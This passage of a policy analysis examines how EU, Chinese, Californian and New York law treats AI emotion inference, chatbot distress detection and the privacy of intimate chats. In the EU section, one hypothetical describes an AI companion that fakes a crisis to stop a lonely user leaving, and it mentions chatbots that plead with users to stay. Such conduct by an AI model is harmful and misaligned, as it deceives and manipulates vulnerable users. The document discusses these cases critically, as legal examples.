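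The think tank also finds it unclear whether the ban covers intentions, such as a plan to resign, because Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban does cover them, and the Commission's guidelines refer to "emotions or intentions" when interpreting it. It is also unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that can also report the speakers' mood.

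### Reasons and exceptions

Recital 44 gives scientific reasons for the ban, citing the limited reliability, specificity and generalisability of emotion recognition, the same weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues found in inferences from faces. It also warns of discrimination and intrusion. These objections apply equally at home, but the ban covers only work and education because of the imbalance of power there. An employee or student may be unable to refuse the system, and the employer or school can act on its mistakes.

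The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The Commission interprets therapeutic use as using a CE-marked medical device, and safety as protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. The use must be strictly necessary and limited in duration and in whom it covers, and the employer may not reuse the data. For example, an employer could measure stress in someone operating dangerous machinery but could not use the readings to judge their performance. A system that helps an employee with autism understand colleagues' emotions can also qualify.

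Suppose the nurse who typed "I can't do this any more" instead says it to a voice assistant that her hospital provides for dictating notes. Despair and fatigue may sound alike in practice, but the definition covers software that detects despair in her voice and excludes software that concludes from it that she is too tired to work safely, because fatigue is a physical state.

The hospital could argue that it needs to detect despair for her safety, but the Commission says the exception doesn't cover detecting burnout or depression at work, or general monitoring of stress. The hospital would have a better case for an alarm that responded only to an immediate danger to life, although it would still have to show that nothing less intrusive would work. It probably couldn't avoid the ban by saying that the alarm detects suicidal intent rather than emotion, since the Future of Privacy Forum says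 the ban could cover suicidal intentions.

### Rules that apply elsewhere

Outside work and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage the risks, test accuracy, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it, but these requirements don't apply yet.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) do not treat language-based companion chatbots as high-risk in themselves, but these chatbots may become so if their developer intends them to infer emotions from voice or video calls. The guidelines also treat a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from voice and heart rate as high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the results, so a developer can't avoid the classification by keeping the results on the user's device.

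Reporting only aggregate results may not avoid it either. The draft's examples include a system that assesses a concert audience's mood by screening individuals' emotions. A microphone that measured only the general noise level in the hall would be different. A developer that scored the emotion in each voice chat would be in a similar position to the concert system, even if it published only averages.

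Article 50(3) adds a duty to inform, which falls on the deployer. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* describes a deployer as an organisation, or a person acting professionally, that uses an AI system in its own operations. This excludes someone chatting at home but presumably covers the company that runs the companion app, which may also be the system's provider.

According to the European Commission (2026), the deployer must clearly tell everyone exposed to an emotion recognition system, including children, that it is operating, no later than their first exposure. A game that reads players' faces could show a pop-up before it starts. The duty also covers systems that analyse recordings, so a developer could not avoid it by storing voice chats and scoring them later.

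The notice can be brief. Article 50(3) does not require the deployer to offer a way to refuse or to give its reasons, although data protection law may require reasons. Giving notice does not make an otherwise unlawful use lawful.

The duty also covers biometric categorisation, the use of biometric data to assign people to groups. An AI companion that guessed a user's age from their voice would normally have to disclose this, even though the Commission does not treat age estimation as high-risk.

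Two other bans apply in all settings and do not depend on biometric data. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

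These bans restrict what a developer does with an inference, not the inference itself. Suppose an AI companion infers from text that a user is lonely and pretends to be in crisis whenever the user tries to leave. That is deceptive, and it would break Article 5(1)(a) if it distorted the user's behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. Losing an evening's sleep would probably not count as significant harm, but being persuaded to stop treatment might. The ban on exploitation would be harder to apply if the user were a healthy adult, because loneliness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. It would be easier to apply if the user were a child.

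### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk requirements for emotion recognition by 16 months. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they reversed nothing that already applied. The ban on inferring emotions therefore remains in force.

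| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on emotion inference at work and in education, harmful manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

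A company that reads customers' emotions from their voices has to inform them but does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements for testing and documentation. The two safeguards were meant to work together, but the high-risk requirements will take effect 16 months after the duty to inform.

The Omnibus also makes it easier to check emotion detectors for bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could use the Act's legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus has extended that basis to providers and deployers of other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary. For example, a developer might use data on users' ethnicity to test whether a text classifier for distress makes more mistakes with one ethnic group than with others.

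### Enforcement so far

No fine for breaking the emotion ban appears to have been made public by early December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for the new bans in Article 5 at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the emotion ban. The maximum for breaching the duty to inform is €15 million or 3%.

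Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, supervises the bans on emotion inference, manipulation and exploitation, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. In September 2026 the agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries. Call centres are an obvious place to look for emotion recognition, but completing an inspection does not mean the agency found a breach of the emotion ban.

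Supervision of the newer rules started more slowly. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had not named a national supervisor for the transparency duties days after they began to apply in August.

The closest precedent is a 2022 decision, made before the AI Act, in which Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and stressed that employees needed separate consideration because of their subordinate position. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the results as ordinary personal data, not biometric data. Data protection law can therefore restrict emotion inference that the AI Act allows, including the analysis of customers'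 emotions.

### Four versions of one product

The table shows how the rules apply to four versions of a chatbot that tries to recognise how its user feels. The bans on manipulation and exploitation apply to all four.

| Version | Ban on emotion inference | High-risk from December 2027 | Duty to inform about emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text companion used at home | No | No | No |
| Same companion with voice analysis | No | Yes | Yes |
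| Assistant that infers an employee's emotions from voice | Yes, unless a medical or safety exception applies | Only if an exception applies | Only if an exception applies |
| Probe that infers emotions from text | No, according to the Commission's interpretation | Not as emotion recognition, but possibly as worker monitoring | No |

A text-only companion chatbot can record that a user seems desperate every night for a year without counting as an emotion recognition system under the Act. Its provider must still ensure that users know they are talking to an AI system, and the GDPR still applies, including the special protection for health data in Article 9.

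Adding voice analysis changes the result if the developer intends the software to infer emotions from sound. This follows from the definition, but how the definition applies to newer voice models is unsettled. A model that processes sound directly may respond more gently to a trembling voice without producing a label such as "sad". It is debatable whether inferring emotions is then one of the model's purposes, though a developer that advertised the companion as sensing the user's mood would find it hard to deny that it is.

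A system that analyses only transcripts of speech probably falls outside the definition too. OpenAI's classifiers for emotional use of ChatGPT's voice mode worked on transcripts, which contain no pitch or tremor. The Commission's distinction between text and biometric data supports this reading, although its example concerns writing rather than transcribed speech.

The employee's assistant is prohibited if it infers emotions from voice, even if the employer never looks at the results, but not if it only takes dictation. A harder case is an employee who talks to their own companion app during a lunch break. The Commission distinguishes between a language app that someone chooses and one that a school requires, which suggests that the ban would not apply here, because the employer did not provide or require the app. The ban probably would apply if the employer supplied the app as a wellbeing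 benefit.

Whether a probe uses biometric data depends on what the model received. Activations computed only from typed words contain no measurement of the user's body. The probe would use biometric data if the model also received the timing of keystrokes, and probably if it processed the user's voice directly, since its activations could then reflect tone as well as words. These are inferences from the definition of biometric data, not a ruling on probes.

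The probe's purpose also matters. Anthropic's proposed alarm for desperation is meant to monitor the model, so even with voice input it might not count as a system for inferring the emotions of "natural persons" (human beings). Yet someone reading its log could learn that a user was in despair. This makes the think tank's question about secondary functions particularly difficult, because a developer may know that the probe picks up users' emotions but not want it to.

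A text probe used at work could also count as high-risk, because the Act separately lists AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, whatever data they use. An employer's system for ranking staff by how frustrated they sounded in messages to a chatbot would probably qualify, though it would not break the emotion ban as the Commission interprets it.

### Whether text deserves different treatment

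The best argument for leaving text out of the ban is that people choose what they disclose in writing, whereas a voice can shake against the speaker's will. People can also state their feelings outright in writing, so some of the scientific objections to inferring emotions from faces don't apply to text.

A ban that included text would also be hard to limit to surveillance. It could cover an email program that warns an employee that a draft sounds angry, or a translation tool designed to preserve a writer's tone. Any chatbot that replies sympathetically to a worker's bad news has in some sense inferred an emotion. Anthropic's research suggests that language models represent emotions as part of processing text, so a literal ban on inferring them could exclude most chatbots from offices and schools.

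But text can reveal more than a face. One message can reveal how someone feels, why, and what they plan to do. An employer couldn't tell from a frown in a meeting that someone is going through a divorce or has stopped taking their medication. In El-Tawil and colleagues' test on unscripted monologues, transcripts were slightly better than audio for judging how negative or positive speakers felt.

The argument from choice also has limits. An employee who chooses to confide in an office chatbot does not necessarily choose what software will infer from their words, and may not expect a manager to receive a distress score.

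Most of the reasons in recital 44 apply to text as well. An employee may be no freer to refuse a compulsory text assistant than a camera. Text classifiers also make many mistakes, as Li and colleagues' test on social media posts showed. The Danish agency's summary of the ban, *Forbudt brug af AI*, states that AI cannot reliably infer people's emotions "from data", without specifying biometric data, but then limits the ban itself to biometric data.

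The distinction is also easy to exploit. An employer barred from analysing its staff's voices for anger could transcribe their calls and analyse the words instead. The employees would be no better protected, although the software would have less information about how they spoke.

The reasons for excluding text therefore count strongly against a ban on all emotion inference, but they do little to justify letting employers store or act on inferences about identifiable workers. The EU has already adopted a rule closer to this distinction for people who work through apps. Its directive on platform work, which the European Commission lists as applying from December 2026, forbids digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data about workers' emotional or psychological state. Because that rule doesn't depend on biometric data, it protects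 a courier who types "I can't do this any more" to a delivery platform's support bot, while the AI Act's emotion ban doesn't cover a nurse who types the same words to her hospital's chatbot.

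## Laws that require chatbot providers to detect distress

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, in force since 15 July 2026, require providers of companion apps to look for signs of extreme emotion in users' text as well as their voices. This requirement would apply if the nurse typed "I can't do this any more" to a companion app in China. Earlier laws on AI companions in California and New York concern what users say about suicide and self-harm, not their emotions in general.

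### Which services the Chinese rules cover

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the Measures with four other government bodies in April 2026. The Measures cover services for the public that simulate a person's character, thinking and style of communication and provide continuing emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research if these don't involve continuing emotional interaction, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of all 32 articles by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa.

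The hospital's dictation assistant would therefore normally be exempt, but a companion the nurse talks to every night would not. General chatbots are harder to classify because users can confide in them too. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft China's technical standards. Hong would count a dialogue as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it has a "structured empathetic style".

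Under Hong's test, a warm, sympathetic chatbot that did not try to recognise emotions would meet only one criterion, so its provider could avoid the duty to detect distress by never looking for it. The test was only a proposal, and when the Measures took effect, an official at a Chinese standards institute said supporting standards were still needed, according to China.com.cn's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026).

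### What changed after the draft

The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) released for comment in December 2025 was more explicit about emotion inference. It would have required providers to be able to recognise a user's state and to assess users' emotions and dependence on the product. The final text omits that sentence and changes several other duties.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
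|---|---|---|
| Users' emotions | Assess emotions and degree of dependence | Act on discovering extreme emotions or signs of dependence |
| Clear danger of suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the chat, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Collecting a guardian's or emergency contact's details | Minors and older people | Users in general |
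| Users who present a major safety risk | Restrict or suspend their service, keep records and report to the authorities | No equivalent duty; the corresponding article now concerns risks in the service itself |
| Training models on chats | Separate consent for any interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |

Providers still need to detect users' emotions, even though the duty to assess them was dropped. Article 13 requires providers to promptly identify the safety risks that users face. Larger services, and any that launch or add companion features, must also submit a safety assessment that covers how they identify users in extreme situations. A provider without a detector would struggle to write that part.

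The change gives providers more choice of method. The draft could have required a running estimate of each user's mood. Under the final text, software could check messages for signs of acute distress and keep no record of the rest. This would be considerably less intrusive, even though the software would still have to process every message.

The regulator also dropped the requirement that a person take over the chat. Singer and Sheehan had called the idea logistically complicated and cited the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

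### What providers must do after detecting distress

Article 13 sets two levels of response. When a provider discovers that a user has extreme emotions, its chatbot must promptly produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. When a user clearly shows signs of a life-threatening situation such as suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

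The second level also applies to users who are suffering, or have suffered, a major financial loss. Contacting another person could protect a user in the middle of a scam, but it could also reveal a gambling debt to the spouse the user was hiding it from. Article 13 does not let users opt out of the contact, and it does not require the provider to warn them first or limit what it tells the other person. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, by comparison, is optional for adults, and ChatGPT warns the user before anyone is told.

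Reserving contact for clear cases is sensible, but mistakes could still be common. If 1% of a companion app's users were at risk of suicide, just over half of the users flagged by a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would not be at risk. OpenAI estimated a far lower rate for ChatGPT, and at a lower rate an even larger share of the flags would be wrong.

Article 18 requires providers to display a pop-up or similar notice that the content comes from AI when a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. Providers must also remind every user to watch the time after each two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the two-hour reminder as applying to users who seem dependent, but Article 18 contains no such limit. The difference matters for privacy because a provider can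 remind every user by timing their use, without assessing whether they are dependent.

### Limits on using and sharing chats

Article 16 requires providers to protect interaction data with measures such as encryption and access controls, and to let users copy and delete their chat histories. Providers may not give the data to third parties unless the user clearly agrees or a law provides otherwise.

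They also need separate consent to train models on interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information. The draft would have required consent for all interaction data, and Singer and Sheehan correctly predicted that the regulator might soften this requirement, since almost all Chinese AI companies train on chats. But under the narrower rule, providers have to run another classifier over intimate conversations to separate out the sensitive data, unless they ask for consent to use all chats or leave all chats out of training.

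The Measures do not specify how long a provider may keep a record that someone seemed suicidal or dependent, but they require providers to keep network logs in accordance with other laws. The draft's duty to report risky users was dropped, but the authorities could still see these users' chats under the exception for disclosures under other laws.

### California and New York

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under the protocol, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer them to a crisis service. Operators must also publish details of the protocol on their websites.

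New York's law, in force since November 2025, is more explicit about detection. It requires an AI companion to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer those users to crisis services. Neither state requires the operator to contact a relative or the police.

California's law also makes more information public than New York's. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The reports may not contain personal information about users. New York's AI companion law requires no such report.

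| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Extreme emotions, clear danger to life, major financial loss, or signs of dependence | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Required inference | Feelings and dependence, as well as the meaning of words | Meaning of the user's words | Meaning of the user's words |
| Response | Calming content, intervention, contact with a guardian or emergency contact, or a pop-up | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service |
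| Reminder during long use | Every two hours, for all users | Every three hours, for known minors | Every three hours, for all users |
| Reporting | Safety assessments to provincial regulators | Annual referral counts and protocols, from July 2027 | None |
| Retention of detection records | No period specified | No period specified | No period specified |
| Privacy safeguard | Limits on sharing and training; rights to copy and delete | No personal information in annual reports | None specific to detection |
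| Enforcement | Regulators | Lawsuits by people harmed by a violation | State attorney general |

The penalties also differ. In China, the Measures themselves set fines of only up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation harms someone's life or health. The power to suspend a service is a much stronger threat to a large company. In California, someone injured by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

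More laws of this kind are likely. Singer and Sheehan noted in February 2026 that other jurisdictions were considering them, and Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act would require chatbots to intervene in a crisis.

### When a duty to respond becomes a duty to infer

All three laws would require a response to a user who writes "I'm going to kill myself tonight". The user has stated the danger, though the provider still has to recognise what the sentence means and whether it is part of a novel.

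The nurse's words, "I can't do this any more", don't explicitly mention suicide. Under the California and New York laws, a provider could reasonably decide that she had not expressed suicidal thoughts, although it might still choose to show a helpline. In China, the provider must also decide whether her emotions are extreme. It can't tell from those words alone, so it would have to use the earlier conversation, her tone if she was speaking, or what it remembers about her. A law requires a provider to infer users' emotions when the provider can't comply by acting only on what users have said about themselves.

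Detecting dependence requires even more evidence, because a single message rarely shows it. The least intrusive approach would be to set a threshold for hours of use, without analysing what the user says. But OpenAI and MIT's trial suggested that hours are a weak sign of harm. For a better measure, a provider would have to examine how users talk to the chatbot over weeks or months.

The American laws could also gradually lead companies to infer distress from indirect signs. New York's standard for reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts may become more demanding as classifiers improve. In California, a bereaved family could argue that a veiled message expressed suicidal intent, which gives companies a reason to look for more than explicit statements. The state's SB 243 also requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, but it does not specify whether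 counting explicit statements is enough.

The Chinese scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for using a single standard to identify vulnerable groups, and propose adding mental condition as a criterion. This could protect an adult with severe depression whom rules based on age overlook. But unless users volunteered a diagnosis, providers would have to infer one, and a lasting label such as "mentally ill" is more sensitive than an alert about a single message.

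### Companions withdrawn in China

Several large companies removed companion features instead of adapting them. Tencent removed its companion service from the chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued theirs, on Doubao and Qianwen, the day the Measures took effect, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Doubao's users had until 15 October to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang, before ByteDance deleted it.

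The features the three companies suspended included customised romantic partners, recreations of dead people and chatbots built around particular characters, according to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026). In its notice, Doubao cited only "product function adjustments". But Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told Science and Technology Daily that the removals were closely related to the features' long-term memory and role settings, which can produce continuing emotional interaction (*AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*, 2026).

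Sixth Tone reported that other chatbots saw an influx of users from Doubao and Qianwen and began to require identity checks. A People's Daily Overseas Edition reporter tried apps including EVE and MoMood for *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) and found that adults had to enter their name, national identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Some platforms locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

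These checks stop users from giving false names, which some of Chiu and Foote's interviewees relied on for privacy. An app that has a user's identity number and a relative's phone number can send help, but it can also link every mistaken label to the user's real identity.

No one yet knows whether the Measures have reduced suicide, distress or dependence. Withdrawals and identity checks show that companies changed their products, but not whether users are better off. Even a fall in flagged conversations on one app would prove little if its most dependent users had moved to another. The referral counts in California's reports will be similarly hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in crisis or that the detector had become more sensitive.

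Zhang (2026) argues in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* that policymakers should also find ways to support people who turn to AI for comfort. Someone who loses an AI companion may have nobody else to talk to, so withdrawing it could itself cause distress that no provider would detect.

### Protecting children without reading their feelings

Supporters of these laws mainly cite the safety of children. After a 14-year-old in Florida killed himself, his mother sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties settled. According to Singer and Sheehan, the case often comes up in Chinese policy discussions.

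Surveys suggest that many Chinese children also confide in AI. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center, more than 20% said they "only wanted to chat with AI", according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). In a hospital team's survey of more than 40,000 pupils in Wenzhou, about 13% used AI so much that it disrupted their daily lives, according to Dong Bihui's *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026). These findings are a reason for caution, but they don't show that chatbots caused the children's difficulties, since lonely children may simply use chatbots more.

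The best argument for detection is that a child in danger may tell a chatbot and nobody else. A rule that applied only after someone complained or a parent noticed would not help that child. Clear statements of suicidal intent are the strongest grounds for acting, and all three laws cover them without requiring a general assessment of a child's emotions.

Other protections don't require providers to infer emotions. China forbids providers to offer minors virtual partners or relatives, requires a guardian's consent for under-14s to use other companion services, and makes providers end a chat promptly when any user asks to leave. Character.AI announced a two-hour daily cap for under-18s and a ban on their open-ended chats, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). The age-based limits require providers to find out which users are children, which raises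 privacy problems of its own, but estimating a child's age reveals less than tracking their moods.

Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that pop-ups and a mode for minors don't prove that a platform has met its obligations. Yao thinks regulators should also ask whether the product's design encourages dependence and whether the platform acts effectively once it finds a risk. Regulators could test the design themselves, for instance by trying to end a conversation and recording whether the chatbot pleads with them to stay.

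## Health-privacy law and the later use of intimate chats

A provider that detects distress, whether or not a law requires it to, holds information that advertisers can use to find customers, AI developers can train on, and a buyer can acquire along with the company. Online therapy services held such information before chatbots did. In March 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the counselling service BetterHelp of giving clients' mental health information to advertising companies after promising to keep it private.

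### BetterHelp's broken promise

New BetterHelp clients filled in a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts and whether they took medication. At several points during sign-up, the company promised to use or disclose their health data only for limited purposes, such as counselling. According to the FTC, it still gave clients' email addresses, IP addresses and information from the questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest.

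BetterHelp also used email addresses, and the fact that their owners had been in therapy, to have Facebook find similar people and advertise to them. This helped bring in tens of thousands of paying clients. A list of therapy clients' email addresses reveals that everyone on it has been in therapy, even though the addresses themselves contain no medical information. BetterHelp put no limits on what the recipients could do with the data, so Facebook and others could use it for their own research and product development.

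According to EPIC's *FTC Fines Online Therapy Company BetterHelp $7.8 Million for Sharing Health Data* (2023), the FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Breaking a privacy promise is a standard example of deception, so the FTC did not need a law specific to medical records.

BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, which the FTC used for partial refunds to people who had paid for BetterHelp's services between August 2017 and December 2020. The FTC's order, which became final in July 2023, bans BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising and requires it to obtain express consent before disclosing personal information to certain third parties for any purpose. BetterHelp also had to limit how long it keeps such data and tell the companies that had received the data to delete it.

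BetterHelp did not admit wrongdoing and said it was committed to its members' privacy, according to Healthcare Dive. The order binds only BetterHelp, but it made future violations much more expensive for the company, with penalties at the time of up to $50,120 each.

### Crisis messages and customer service software

BetterHelp shared data that identified its clients. Crisis Text Line, a US charity that counsels people in crisis by text message, removed identifying details before sharing messages with Loris.ai, a company in which it had a stake, but still faced a public outcry. Loris used the data to develop software that helps customer service agents understand the sentiment of a chat, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

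Politico reported in January 2022 that Crisis Text Line was sharing data with Loris, and the charity stopped within days. It had described the data as "fully scrubbed and anonymized". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, argued that commercial use of intimate messages crossed an ethical line however thoroughly the charity had scrubbed them. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, founding board member danah boyd wrote that the board had concluded it was "wrong to share texter data" with Loris.

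Dena Trujillo (2025), writing for Crisis Text Line in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, said the charity had wanted its methods for calming conversations to reach more people and hoped to raise money for its own work. It gained nothing financially, and in 2022 it required Loris to return or delete any data it had accessed. Deleting messages would not, by itself, undo their effect on software already trained on them.

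Silicon Republic reported that texters could read a consent document, but critics doubted that they understood it. Someone looking for help in the middle of the night is unlikely to weigh the terms of a data partnership. Removing names makes a stranger less likely to recognise a texter, but it doesn't address the complaint that people wrote to get help and the charity used their words for something else. Most privacy laws don't address that complaint either, because they stop applying once data is truly anonymous.

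### Why HIPAA usually doesn't cover a chatbot

The main US medical-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies based on who holds the information, not how sensitive it is. It covers health insurers, clearing houses that process medical claims, healthcare providers that carry out transactions such as billing electronically, and contractors that handle patient data for any of these.

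The developer of a general chatbot is usually none of these. Jen King (2025) of Stanford University made this point to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, and said that people increasingly use such chatbots for mental health support anyway. If the nurse who typed "I can't do this any more" told a therapist that she thought she was depressed, HIPAA would normally protect the therapist's notes, but it wouldn't protect the same statement typed into ChatGPT at home.

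A chatbot supplied by her hospital wouldn't necessarily protect her better. HIPAA would cover what she dictated about her patients, but it excludes employment records that a hospital holds as an employer, and a note about her own mood might well be one.

Even companies that sell healthcare online can be hard to classify. Before the BetterHelp settlement, US lawmakers worried that therapy apps were exploiting a "regulatory gray area", according to CyberScoop.

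Chatbot users also lack the legal privilege that usually keeps conversations with a therapist out of court. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Privacy Is an Oxymoron* (2025) observes that people talk to chatbots as if they had this privilege. It cites Sam Altman, who acknowledged that OpenAI must hand over chats if a court requires it and said that they should be as private as a conversation with a therapist. In its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), saying that it treats users' data as among the most sensitive in their digital lives. A developer can resist such a demand, but it can be sure of having nothing to hand over only if it deletes the chats on schedule.

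### Laws that reach further

The FTC can act against companies that HIPAA doesn't cover. In the same week as its action against BetterHelp, it finalised a $1.5 million settlement with GoodRx, a telehealth and prescription discount company, for failing to tell consumers that it shared their health data with Facebook, Google and others. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they run their companion chatbots, including how they use or share what people tell the chatbots.

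Section 5 is weaker where a company has promised little. A developer is harder to accuse of deception if it discloses in its privacy policy that staff may read chats. The FTC would then have to show that the practice was unfair, meaning that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by other benefits. It is much harder to show that an unwanted reading of someone's chat is a substantial injury than to show that a company broke a promise.

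Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024, fills more of the gap. It protects information that can reasonably be linked to a consumer and identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. The Act expressly includes health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. It also counts inferring such data as collecting it, so a company can't avoid the Act by arguing that the user never mentioned a diagnosis.

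Under the Act, a company needs consent to collect health data unless the collection is necessary for something the consumer requested. Sharing the data requires separate consent, with a similar exception. Selling it requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Both consumers and the state attorney general can sue. The first private lawsuit, filed against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data from phone apps.

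The EU's GDPR is broader still. Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data, among other sensitive categories, unless one of its listed exceptions applies. Health data means personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals information about their health status. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the sensitive categories widely in three recent cases:

- In *OT* (2022), the Court considered a Lithuanian rule under which officials' declarations of interests, including the names of their partners, appeared online. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation indirectly, and the Court held that this was enough for Article 9 to apply.
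- In *Meta Platforms* (2023), which concerned data about people's visits to other websites and apps, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. Nor does it matter whether the company was trying to obtain sensitive information.
- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the customer may be buying them for someone else. A certain degree of probability is enough.

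These cases suggest that a probe's mistaken conclusion about a user can count as health data, not just personal data. They also pose a problem for Anthropic's proposed alarm for desperation, because Article 9 would apply to a log that revealed something about a user's mental health, even if the aim was to monitor only the model.

Critics of this approach can fairly object that almost any data reveals something about health if a company analyses it closely enough. A grocery order, for example, might suggest diabetes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new exception to Article 9, separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, for sensitive data that remains in AI training sets or systems despite efforts to keep it out. The exception would do little to help the developer of a classifier built to detect depression, because such a classifier is designed to produce health data.

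### One record: "possible depression"

Suppose a classifier reads several of the nurse's late-night chats and attaches the note "possible depression" to her account. The note names a medical condition and is linked to a person, so it would probably be health data in the EU from the moment the software produced it. Given the ruling on pharmacy orders, that would be so even though the condition is only "possible", and even if the note were wrong. No court appears to have ruled on a chatbot classifier's label, so this is an inference from cases about other kinds of data.

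A developer couldn't necessarily avoid health-privacy law by choosing a milder label. "Frustrated with software" reveals nothing about health, but "low mood, 14 nights in a row" could reveal as much as "possible depression". A count of how many users received the label last month would normally fall outside the law if nobody could trace it to individuals.

Deleting the note quickly would reduce the risk to the nurse, but the developer would still need a legal basis because the GDPR covers even brief processing. The text of her chats may also be health data if she has mentioned, say, her antidepressants, and the developer would then need an Article 9 exception for the chats as well as for its classifier.

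Explicit consent is the most obvious exception. The developer could ask her whether its software may look for signs of depression to suggest support, and let her keep using the chatbot if she refuses. Withdrawing consent would have to be as easy as giving it. A sentence in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and consent to receive support wouldn't cover training a model or choosing advertisements.

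Consent works poorly for crisis detection because some of the people most at risk would refuse or never see the question. A developer might instead argue that it is protecting the user's life, but Article 9's exception for vital interests applies only where the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. That could cover someone who has lost consciousness after an overdose, but would rarely cover someone still typing coherent messages. Article 9 has no exception for a company's legitimate interest in safety, which can justify processing ordinary personal data.

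Another exception covers substantial public interest, but it requires a basis in EU or national law. The UK, which kept the GDPR's structure after leaving the EU, has such a law. It allows organisations to process health data to protect children and adults at risk when, for example, they can't reasonably be expected to obtain consent. Without a similar law, a provider in an EU country has an uncertain legal basis for scanning everyone's chats for suicidal intent. Facebook excluded the EU when it began extending its software for detecting suicidal posts to other countries in 2017.

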